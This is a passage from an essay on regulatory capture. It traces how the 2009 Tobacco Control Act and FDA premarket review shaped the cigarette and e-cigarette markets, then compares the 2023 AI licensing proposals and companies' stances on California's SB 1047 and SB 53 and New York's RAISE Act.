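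Several clauses, including the menthol exemption and the industry's seats on the scientific committee, went beyond what the Act's health purpose required. Most of these helped cigarette companies in general. In the documents, Philip Morris threatened to kill a bill over one clause, which concerned lawsuits by smokers. Its competitors also needed protection from those lawsuits.

Philip Morris also accepted rules that it had opposed in 2001 and that would probably reduce its sales, such as the picture warnings and the ban on the word "light." This is better evidence of how much it wanted a law than of good intentions. Its competitors had to obey the same rules, and in return the Act protected all these companies from new competitors. Philip Morris never endorsed a measure that would have cut smoking without protecting existing brands, such as an order to reduce nicotine until cigarettes were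 no longer addictive.

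## What the 2009 Tobacco Control Act did to competition, 2009 to 2026

R.J. Reynolds had warned that limits on advertising would freeze the cigarette market with Marlboro on top. For several years the market did look frozen, with Marlboro at about 42 percent of American retail sales in 2009 and about 44 percent in the mid-2010s. Its share has since fallen below its 2009 level. Zacks puts it at 40.5 percent for 2025, down 1.2 points in a year, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026) puts it at 39.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026. Philip Morris USA, the Altria subsidiary that makes Marlboro, had about half the market when the Act passed and now has roughly 45 percent.

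The early gain is weak evidence that the Act favored Marlboro, because Lorillard, which had lobbied against the bill, gained share in the same years. Its Newport brand was growing, and the menthol exemption protected it. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, so the two companies that had fought the bill became one larger competitor. The later losses fit the predictions even less well. Zacks attributes them partly to smokers switching to cheaper brands, which the Act's registration and inspection duties should have hurt most.

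Meanwhile the whole market shrank, from about 290 billion cigarettes sold in the United States in 2009 to about 173 billion in 2022, a drop of 40 percent. Much of the decline would probably have happened without the Act. Smoking had been falling for decades, states were raising taxes and banning smoking in bars, and the federal tax on a pack rose from 39 cents to $1.01 in April 2009, two months before President Obama signed the bill. Altria (2026) estimates that cigarette volume now falls by 2.5 percent a year because more smokers leave the market than enter it, and by about another half a percent because smokers switch to other nicotine products. Price increases reduce it further.

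Altria's figures also suggest that the advantage might lie in prices rather than market share. The company estimates that a 10 percent rise in price reduces cigarette sales by only 3.5 percent, which leaves revenue about 6 percent higher. If the Act kept new brands away, the established companies could raise prices with less fear that a newcomer would undercut them, and Reynolds would have gained along with Philip Morris. Cigarette makers have raised prices steadily since 2009, but they also did so before then, and nobody can observe what prices would have been without the Act.

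An event study of the Act's passage would have trouble settling this. The Senate had passed a similar bill in 2004 and the House in 2008, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so investors had little left to learn by June 2009. Tobacco shares did move later on news about the picture warnings that the Act required on cigarette packs, as though investors expected the pictures to reduce sales. Philip Morris had accepted picture warnings in 2009. In December 2024 it sued to stop the FDA rule that required them, and after a district court struck down the rule, it asked an appeals court to uphold that decision (Caulder (2026), in *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*).

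### Two routes to market

FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* describes two main ways for a company to get the agency's permission to sell a new tobacco product. Under the easier one, substantial equivalence, the FDA compares the product with one that was on sale on February 15, 2007, or one it has already found equivalent. The new product passes if it has the same characteristics, or if its differences raise no different questions of public health.

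The harder way to get a new product onto the market is a premarket tobacco product application, or PMTA. The company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health," taking into account both the smokers who might quit because of it and the people who might start using nicotine.

A new cigarette can take the easier route because it can be compared with many older cigarettes. An e-cigarette, which heats a nicotine liquid into an aerosol without burning anything, generally can't, because hardly any were on sale in the United States in February 2007. The law therefore sets a lower standard for the more dangerous product. Congress chose the date before e-cigarettes mattered, so nobody planned it to keep them out, but it gave cigarettes an advantage once the FDA applied the same rules to both.

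Even the easier route became slow. In 2011 the FDA received about 3,600 equivalence reports and could not come close to reviewing them in the planned 180 days. In fiscal year 2025 it cleared two cigarettes through equivalence reports and 45 through the exemption for minor modifications, and refused 653. Hardly anyone has tried the harder route with a cigarette. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024 the agency received six such applications and authorized two cigarettes, both very low in nicotine and made by a small company, 22nd Century Group. The barrier to new products has therefore held for ordinary cigarettes, and it has protected all the old brands.

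### The extension to e-cigarettes in 2016

At first the Act covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. In May 2016 the FDA extended it to nearly all other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. Companies could keep existing products on sale for a time while they applied. The agency later postponed the application deadline to 2022, but pediatricians sued, and a federal court in Maryland moved it up to September 2020.

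The FDA had estimated that an application would cost about $130,000 on average for a nicotine liquid and about $470,000 for a device. Each flavor in each strength is a separate product, so a vape shop that mixed 40 flavors in five strengths would need 200 authorizations, at a cost of $26 million. A $130,000 application adds about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each pod if a company sells 50 million pods, but $26 to the cost of each bottle if it sells 5,000 bottles. The real cost can be much higher. CSP Daily News' *FDA Frustration Sees Tobacco Companies Choosing New Path* reports that an Altria subsidiary's application for its on! PLUS nicotine pouches, sold in three flavors and three strengths, ran to more than 25,000 pages.

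FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026) gives the results for all tobacco products, almost all of them e-cigarettes:

| Fiscal year | Received | Turned away before scientific review | Denied | Authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,016,100 | 369 | 6 | 2 |
| 2021 | 17,362,615 | 6,401,073 | 1,201,817 | 1 |
| 2022 | 1,221,484 | 990,580 | 30,079 | 27 |
| 2023 | 14,350 | 17,327,813 | 6,869 | 3 |
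| 2024 | 3,631 | 30,120 | 62,848 | 11 |

The number of authorizations is more informative than the very low success rate, because one company alone had applied for more than 17 million products and many other applications left out basic facts such as the ingredients or the test methods. In five years the FDA authorized 44 products, 34 of them e-cigarettes. In fiscal 2025 it added five e-cigarettes and 20 nicotine pouches, small packets that users put under the lip, and it denied applications for 187,071 e-cigarettes.

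Flavored e-cigarettes fared worst. Because teenagers like the flavors, the FDA wanted proof that a flavored product helped adults give up smoking more than a tobacco-flavored one did. The proof had to come from a randomized trial, a study following the same smokers over time, or something equally reliable. NicQuid, a maker of nicotine liquids, had submitted only surveys taken at a single point in time, which didn't test its own products. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out the FDA's denials of applications from NicQuid and several other companies, ruling that the agency should have asked for public comment before adopting this standard (*NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration*, 2026). The FDA has to reconsider the applications, but the companies have not won authorization.

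### Bootleggers and Baptists again

Bruce Yandle thought the 2016 rule fit his own theory. *Baptists, Bootleggers & Electronic Cigarettes*, which he wrote with Jonathan Adler, Roger Meiners and Andrew Morriss, argued that e-cigarettes threatened the makers of cigarettes, the makers of nicotine gum and patches, and the governments that collect tobacco taxes. All of them had reason to want e-cigarettes regulated like cigarettes, and anti-smoking groups supplied the moral case. Adler wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that Altria's and Reynolds's support for the FDA's proposal was unsurprising. The rule would make e-cigarettes less attractive compared with cigarettes and reduce competition in the e-cigarette business, which both companies had entered.

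In a magazine version of the argument, Adler, Meiners and colleagues disclosed that NJOY, a large e-cigarette company, had paid them for a study of the market, though it had not controlled the article. *E-Cigarette Regulation*, a reply on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, objected that their theory went further than the facts supported.

Altria's support had limits, since it also backed a bill in Congress that would have exempted e-cigarettes already on sale from the premarket application. The bill would have helped thousands of small competitors as well as Altria, so backing it doesn't fit a plan to eliminate them. It would also have left the market open to newcomers, because makers of later e-cigarettes could have taken the easier route of comparing their products with those already on sale.

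The list of authorized products partly supports the theory. The e-cigarettes that the FDA authorized came from Reynolds, Japan Tobacco, NJOY, Juul and, in May 2026, Glas, an independent company. The FDA said the Glas authorization was its first for an e-cigarette with a flavor other than tobacco or menthol. No shop that mixed its own liquids received an authorization. The pattern is clearer for nicotine pouches. ZYN belongs to Philip Morris International, which Altria spun off in 2008, Velo to Reynolds, and on! to Altria through its subsidiary Helix Innovations. FDA's *CTP Newsroom* records 24 authorizations for Velo on a single day in October 2026.

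However, NJOY and Juul were independent when the FDA first authorized their products, and both investments went badly for Altria. In December 2018 it paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, then the leading e-cigarette company. Juul soon faced lawsuits and a public outcry over teenage vaping. Altria gave up the stake in March 2023, when it was worth a small fraction of that price, two years before the FDA authorized Juul's products. Altria then bought NJOY for $2.75 billion, largely because NJOY already had an authorized device, the Ace. Juul sued over patents, and in 2025 a trade ruling forced the Ace off the market. NJOY applied for approval of a modified Ace that November and was still waiting in September 2026. A large company could afford the applications, but its size didn't help it choose the right product or avoid someone else's patents.

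### The vapes that nobody authorized

The rule also failed to keep competitors out. Shops kept selling unauthorized disposable vapes, mostly Chinese and often fruit-flavored. Altria's chief executive, Billy Gifford, told investors in early 2026 that illicit products made up more than 70 percent of the e-cigarette category, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's Fourth-Quarter Revenues Dip*. Gifford has an interest in stressing the problem, but independent figures show a similar pattern. In a 2025 national survey, 66.3 percent of the school students who vaped said they mostly used disposables, compared with 12 percent for pods or cartridges.

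The government tried to keep unauthorized e-cigarettes out of the country. In fiscal 2025 two joint operations with customs officers seized more than 6.5 million of them, worth well over $100 million and nearly all from China. The FDA refused entry to more than 9,000 tobacco products that year, up from 100 two years earlier. But shops that sold illegal vapes faced little risk from federal fines. The agency inspected about 119,000 shops and sought fines from about 20 of them for selling unauthorized products. At roughly $21,000 a fine, that averages less than $4 per shop inspected, which a shop could earn from one or two vapes. These figures leave out state enforcement, and most of the inspections were for sales to minors. In June 2026 a court voided a $19,000 fine against a company that sold unauthorized vapes, because the company had not had a jury trial (Law360's *Mealey's Tobacco*).

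The FDA funds its tobacco work with fees of up to $712 million a year from makers and importers of cigarettes, cigars and other traditional products. Cigarette companies pay much of this, while e-cigarette companies pay nothing, though they account for a sizable part of the work. The law also requires only American factories to register, so the agency has little information about foreign ones. In June 2026, it proposed a rule to close that gap.

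The large companies first asked for enforcement. In October 2023 Reynolds asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of illegal disposable vapes. By 2025 Reynolds was selling an unauthorized vape of its own, the trade site Vaping360 reported in *Big Tobacco Is Fed Up With the FDA*. Reynolds argued that the product was legal because the FDA had missed its 180-day deadline for deciding on the application. Altria used the same argument to launch its on! PLUS pouches that fall, some months before the FDA authorized the first of them.

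In May 2026 the FDA gave the companies part of what they wanted. Under its *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), the agency will generally not act against unauthorized vapes and pouches if their makers have a reasonably complete application under review and the products aren't designed to appeal to children. This helps companies that can afford a complete application but not importers who never applied, whose products remain illegal. The FDA finalized the policy days after executives of companies that wanted it had dined with President Trump, according to a Health Policy Institute of Ohio summary of New York Times reporting. In July health organizations sued to overturn it, Reuters reported. They included the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated the 2009 bill with Philip Morris.

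Altria went further in September and sued the FDA through Helix and NJOY. In its *Complaint* (2026), Helix Innovations asks a Texas court to strike down the agency's 2021 rule on premarket applications and to stop it from enforcing the premarket requirement against any Helix or NJOY product that has waited more than 180 days. Each authorization the two companies had won took 361 to 1,564 days. The agency rejected one set of applications after 179 days because they included an outdated version of a form, and 45 others had been waiting since May 2020. Reynolds has asked to join the suit, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The companies say they still want high standards and a review before sale. They may mean it, because faster review would help them, while ending review would also legalize their Chinese competitors' products.

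Raising rivals' costs through regulation works only if the rivals comply, and the importers ignored the rule. Altria paid for scientists and tests and waited years, while the importers sold the flavors customers wanted and changed them as tastes changed. The rule shut out small American firms that tried to comply, and the importers then took the customers those firms might have had. The strategy may have worked better for cigarettes because smokers could already buy the ones they liked legally, so there was less demand for illegal brands.

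### Smoking since 2009

Between 2009 and 2023, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent to about 11 percent, and the number of smokers fell from about 46 million to a little over 25 million. This decline matters much more to public health than whether Philip Morris gained or lost a few points of market share, but it is hard to say how much of the decline the Act caused. Taxes and smoking bans contributed, and smoking had already been falling for a long time.

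The FDA has also not used the strongest powers the Act gave it. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Earlier that month, just before President Biden left office, the agency proposed to limit the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to keep people addicted, but it had not adopted the rule by the end of October 2026. Health groups had accepted the bill's protections for existing brands partly in return for powers like these.

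For e-cigarettes, the effect on health could be good or bad. When the FDA authorized Juul's newer device in August 2026, it found that a substantial proportion of adult smokers who used the device had switched completely, and that more switched with the menthol pod than the tobacco one (CStore Decisions' *FDA Authorizes Three New Vape Products*). If so, years of delay probably kept some people smoking, though illegal vapes may have helped others quit. The rule may also have kept some teenagers from starting, since vaping among young people has fallen from its 2019 peak as enforcement increased. It is too early to judge the effect from deaths. Smoking and secondhand smoke still kill an estimated 490,000 Americans a year, but the diseases take decades to develop, and most of the people dying now began smoking long before the Act.

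## The first calls for AI licensing and the accusation of a moat, 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate the AI industry. OpenAI wanted licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission before developing or releasing a product. No American agency had yet tried to impose licensing, whereas DuPont and Philip Morris had fought regulators for years before they supported regulation. Fear of regulation explains much of what Philip Morris did, but it is therefore a weaker explanation for OpenAI's request. It still has some force, because senators regretted not regulating social media and the European Union was already writing an AI law.

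### What would have needed a license

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked Congress to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities." Registration is a much weaker rule than licensing, but in person he clearly preferred licensing. Hendrix (2023) records in *Transcript* that he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release.

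Altman said the easiest way to set the licensing threshold was by the amount of computation used to train a model, but he preferred to set it by what the model could do. His examples included helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. The chatbots of 2023 could arguably do the latter already, so a regulator who took him literally might have licensed models he meant to exempt. He told one senator that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today." Startups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would have had lighter rules. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he said, and he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't.

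In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators that June, Altman (2023) proposed licensing only future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe." GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would presumably have needed no license, nor would an equally capable model from a competitor. The Tobacco Control Act, by contrast, exempted brands already on sale but not later ones that were no worse. Under Altman's proposal, OpenAI might well have been the first company to need a license. But he also called it an open question how to define the models that needed one and how to avoid burdening smaller firms, so nobody had yet settled which models would be exempt.

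OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, addressed future systems that would outperform experts in most fields. It proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below that threshold would be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. Such an agreement would be closer to a cartel than licensing is, since competitors who slow down together keep their relative positions, although the founders wanted a new organization to back it.

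Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed Altman's call nine days after the hearing. Its paper *Governing AI* proposed separate licenses for companies that develop "highly capable" models and for the datacenters that run them. A developer would have to announce large training runs in advance, assess the dangers, let outside experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Microsoft wanted to exempt the many existing models and to rely mostly on existing law for the applications built on them.

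The datacenter license suited Microsoft's business because Microsoft rents out datacenters, and developers of the most capable models would have had to use licensed ones. Microsoft said that smaller operators could qualify and that developers could build their own datacenters, but a large cloud company could spread the cost of the required security over many more customers. Fortune (2023) predicted that the plan would be controversial because some people feared that large corporations would shape the rules.

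In July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the most detailed argument for such rules. Most of the 24 authors worked at universities and research institutes, but several worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave three reasons for regulating a model before its release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and copies can spread fast. It proposed safety standards, registration and some way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. Its authors thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified.

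The outline for a law that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September went further. It required a license for "sophisticated general-purpose AI models," such as GPT-4, and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It stated no exemption for small companies or open-source projects. Hawley had told Altman in May that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and the outline included conflict-of-interest rules for the new body's staff. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the outline "a strong and positive step" in his testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023). He also said that most AI models needed no new legislation and that Congress should consider the effect on open-source models. Critics often left out the exemptions in the companies' proposals, but the senators' outline gave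 them reason to doubt that those exemptions would survive in Congress.

### The Google memo

On 4 May, twelve days before Altman testified, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. In February Meta had given researchers a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were circulating online. Programmers outside the large companies then adapted it cheaply. The engineer wrote that these programmers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

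The timing made the request for licenses look like an attempt to have the government supply the missing moat. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a short blog post, drew this connection but granted that Altman probably meant well. The blogger added that a licensing rule would stop only the domestic competitors who obeyed it and leave foreign ones free, which is roughly what happened with e-cigarettes.

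The memo is weaker evidence than its title suggests. One engineer at Google, a rival of OpenAI, wrote it, and he advised Google to work with open-source developers, not to seek regulation. The cheap models that worried him were the kind OpenAI wanted to exempt from licensing. Licensing could have hurt open-source developers only indirectly. They depended on a large company to train a powerful model and release its weights, so if Meta had needed permission to release its next model, they might have had no new one to build on.

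### Andreessen, Ng, LeCun and Howard

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from startups and open-source competition. He also counted some apparent Baptists as bootleggers because universities and activist groups paid them to warn about AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, but the resulting law left those banks larger than before.

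Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. He called licensing proposals based on that fear "massively, colossally dumb." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting the "regulatory capture of the AI industry." LeCun thought that scientists who warned of catastrophe were unintentionally helping them, and that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

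The most persuasive version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organization fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. If regulators required this guarantee before release, he argued, in practice only the developer and the government would have the full model, which they could use to gain more power, while everyone else would get restricted access. He preferred to regulate harmful uses.

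Microsoft's blueprint supports part of Howard's fear. It would have licensed the most capable models for "permitted uses in a licensed AI data center," with monitoring after release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't meet those terms. The threshold would have exempted small open models, but developers of models above it would probably have had to stop releasing weights. Supporters of licensing could reply that this was the purpose, since no one can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it. The two sides would then disagree about how dangerous such models would be, which doesn't depend on who profits.

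The critics had commercial interests too. Meta earned its money from advertising, and giving its models away limited what OpenAI and Google could charge for theirs. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Andreessen's firm had invested in AI startups, and in December it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. But TechCrunch had reported in April that the firm was buying shares in OpenAI, so it might also have profited from a moat.

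### Supporters with nothing to sell

Licensing also had supporters outside the leading companies, which would be less likely if it had been those companies' scheme. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing that regulators approve AI models much as they approve aircraft, lists Altman and Amodei as supporters of such approval, along with Gary Marcus and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, testified beside Altman. He told the senators that a badly designed rule could "keep out the little players," but he still wanted a safety review before any company released a model to a hundred million people. He also said that Altman's sincerity was apparent in person, which is some evidence of Altman's motives but little evidence of those of OpenAI's investors.

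The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton had no obvious commercial gain from giving up a senior job there. Some other supporters were less independent than they looked. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a charity funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices, and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. This supports Andreessen's remark about paid Baptists, though people who take jobs warning about AI were often already worried about it.

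The large companies didn't agree with one another either. A Google paper, which Microsoft quoted a week later, urged governments to have "sectoral regulators" apply existing powers to AI. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it wanted a standards agency to advise existing regulators and did not want a "Department of AI." When Senator Lindsey Graham asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Google had its own advanced models and could have afforded any license fee, so if licensing obviously protected established developers, Google had the same reason to want it. Its opposition is evidence against an industry-wide plan, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Microsoft, which had just overtaken Google in public attention and may have expected more from a new agency than from the old ones.

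In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, a sentence Blumenthal quoted at the hearing. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published soon afterward, Altman asked governments to regulate its development, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys." He therefore didn't invent the danger to protect ChatGPT. But his wording suggests how a sincere person could favor rules that helped his own company, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

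### OpenAI in Brussels

The European Union's draft AI Act placed its heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained records of OpenAI's lobbying on the draft and published them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that could have classed systems like ChatGPT as high-risk because they produce text or images that people might mistake for human work. The European Parliament's June 2023 version left out that amendment and gave makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties.

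OpenAI sent the paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licenses, so critics exaggerate a little when they describe the two as simultaneous. But the positions overlapped. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

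This evidence doesn't fit the simplest version of the moat accusation. The duties on high-risk systems would have cost a small company more per customer than they would have cost OpenAI, so a company that wanted any expensive rule it could survive should have welcomed them. The evidence fits no better with the view that OpenAI simply wanted regulation. The European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was selling, whereas the license would have applied to models it had not yet built and would have cost it nothing in 2023.

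OpenAI's defenders can answer that the company held the same view in both places. In May 2023, OpenAI said that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that only much more powerful systems needed special treatment. That position is coherent, but it is also very convenient for a company with a successful product, and it would not really be tested until lawmakers proposed binding rules for the next generation of models. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

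### Capture without bad intentions

Even if Altman was entirely sincere, he could have helped create an agency that protected OpenAI. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, accepts that the most advanced AI needs oversight. But his paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would be a poor choice, both for practical reasons and because of the incentives of the people who would run it and lobby it.

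Those incentives closely resemble the ones Stigler described. An agency that decides who may release a model controls entry to the industry, so every company has a reason to influence it for as long as it exists, whatever its founders intended. An agency licensing advanced AI would also depend heavily on the companies for expertise. In 2023, Microsoft offered to help governments define the threshold for a license and the requirements. The offer may have been generous, and officials would have needed the help, but it would have given a company subject to licensing a part in writing the rules. At the May hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that unless Congress gave a new agency enough scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em."

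The exemption for small companies could also shrink without anyone lobbying against it. Ball estimates that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If so, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million to match a year later and $1 million the year after that. A license requirement for every model above that level of ability would at first cover a few giants and, two years later, companies with a few dozen employees. The regulator could keep raising the threshold, as Altman suggested, but the license holders would then have a reason to object. They could do so sincerely, because a model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous if it costs less to train.

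Ball proposes instead that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. No company would need permission to enter the market. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008 did, though Ball includes measures to prevent this. The protection from lawsuits would also be worth most to the companies with the most users. Developers of open-weight models might find it hard to qualify because, as Ball acknowledges, they often can't monitor how people use a model and can't stop others from removing its safeguards.

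## How AI companies lined up on state safety laws, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and companies had to take sides. None of the bills required a license. Many smaller companies objected, but so did most of the leading developers. If safety rules protected the largest developers from competition, those developers should have welcomed the bills and their smaller rivals should have opposed them. The licensing proposals of 2023 were a poor test of this theory because Congress never turned them into law.

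### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), its main duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to test whether such a model could help someone attack public infrastructure or cause mass casualties, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers. The amended version also required them to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Companies that failed to do so could face lawsuits and civil penalties.

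Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to object to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a practical reason to fear liability, because it was giving away its Llama models and could not control what people did with them. Microsoft also sent a long letter, and The Markup counts the company among the opponents.

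OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for licenses. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal agencies were better equipped to handle biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It supported three federal bills that, as it described them, would give congressional backing to a federal AI safety institute, provide computing resources to researchers and train workers, so none would have imposed much on OpenAI. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Two days later, former employees wrote in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill.

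OpenAI had a reasonable case for federal rules, since national security is a federal responsibility. But Wiener had told startup founders that he did not expect Washington to act, and Congress passed no comparable law in 2024 or 2025.

Among the leading developers, Anthropic came closest to an endorsement. Its letter of 23 July was headed "support if amended," though Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It wanted California to drop a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and most enforcement of safety standards before harm occurred. Under its proposal, companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state could punish them for having no plan or for lying about it. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Lawmakers adopted many of these changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin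 Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but said it was not certain.

These amendments are poor evidence that Anthropic was using regulation to keep out competitors. Stigler expected incumbents to want an agency that controls entry to their industry, but Anthropic asked California not to create a new agency. It also wanted the law to exempt companies that adapted someone else's large model, unless they spent at least $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. That would have exempted nearly every small developer. A less flattering request was to delete the bill's section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which might have helped small customers. Anthropic wanted it removed because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

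Anthropic could still have gained on some competitors. The bill required safety plans much like the one Anthropic already had, and Anthropic complained in its August letter that some companies had not adopted any. Complying would have been less work for Anthropic than for those companies. But Google and OpenAI, which by Anthropic's own account had similar plans, opposed the bill even though they would have had the same advantage.

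Elon Musk, whose company xAI was little more than a year old, said on 26 August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. Neither xAI nor Anthropic led the market then. Companies that are behind may support a rule that slows the leader, but SB 1047 would have bound xAI and Anthropic too.

The small companies' opposition fits the moat theory better. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter that Y Combinator, which invests in new companies, circulated against the bill. On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sent a letter of concern with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organizations that distribute open models. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine, but Mozilla had also spent years defending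 open software.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this argument most fully in a letter of 2 August. It wrote that large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle certifications and audits, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. This is the theory of raising rivals' fixed costs, and it is sound for any startup the law covered.

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's $100 million threshold largely meaningless because, it said, even young companies routinely exceeded it. The firm cited the many startups that had raised more than $100 million to train their models, but the threshold applied to the cost of a single model. Its objection about developers who modified existing models was stronger, because the version of the bill it was reading set no minimum cost for them. Lawmakers later added a minimum of $10 million. The firm disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly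 100 AI companies, and several had raised enough money that the bill might eventually have applied to them.

Large companies also argued on behalf of small ones. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined a coalition that still opposed the bill after the August amendments. The coalition told lawmakers that the bill would affect companies far beyond the biggest ones (CCIA, 2024).

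Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill exempted small companies by covering only the largest and most expensive models, and he objected to this limit because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed on 29 September. It left out SB 1047's compulsory audits and duty of reasonable care, and mainly requires disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that use the most computing power to train their models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report how they assessed each new model, and normally tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days. Anthropic had asked for the 15-day deadline in 2024, when SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

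New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original text barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

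| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
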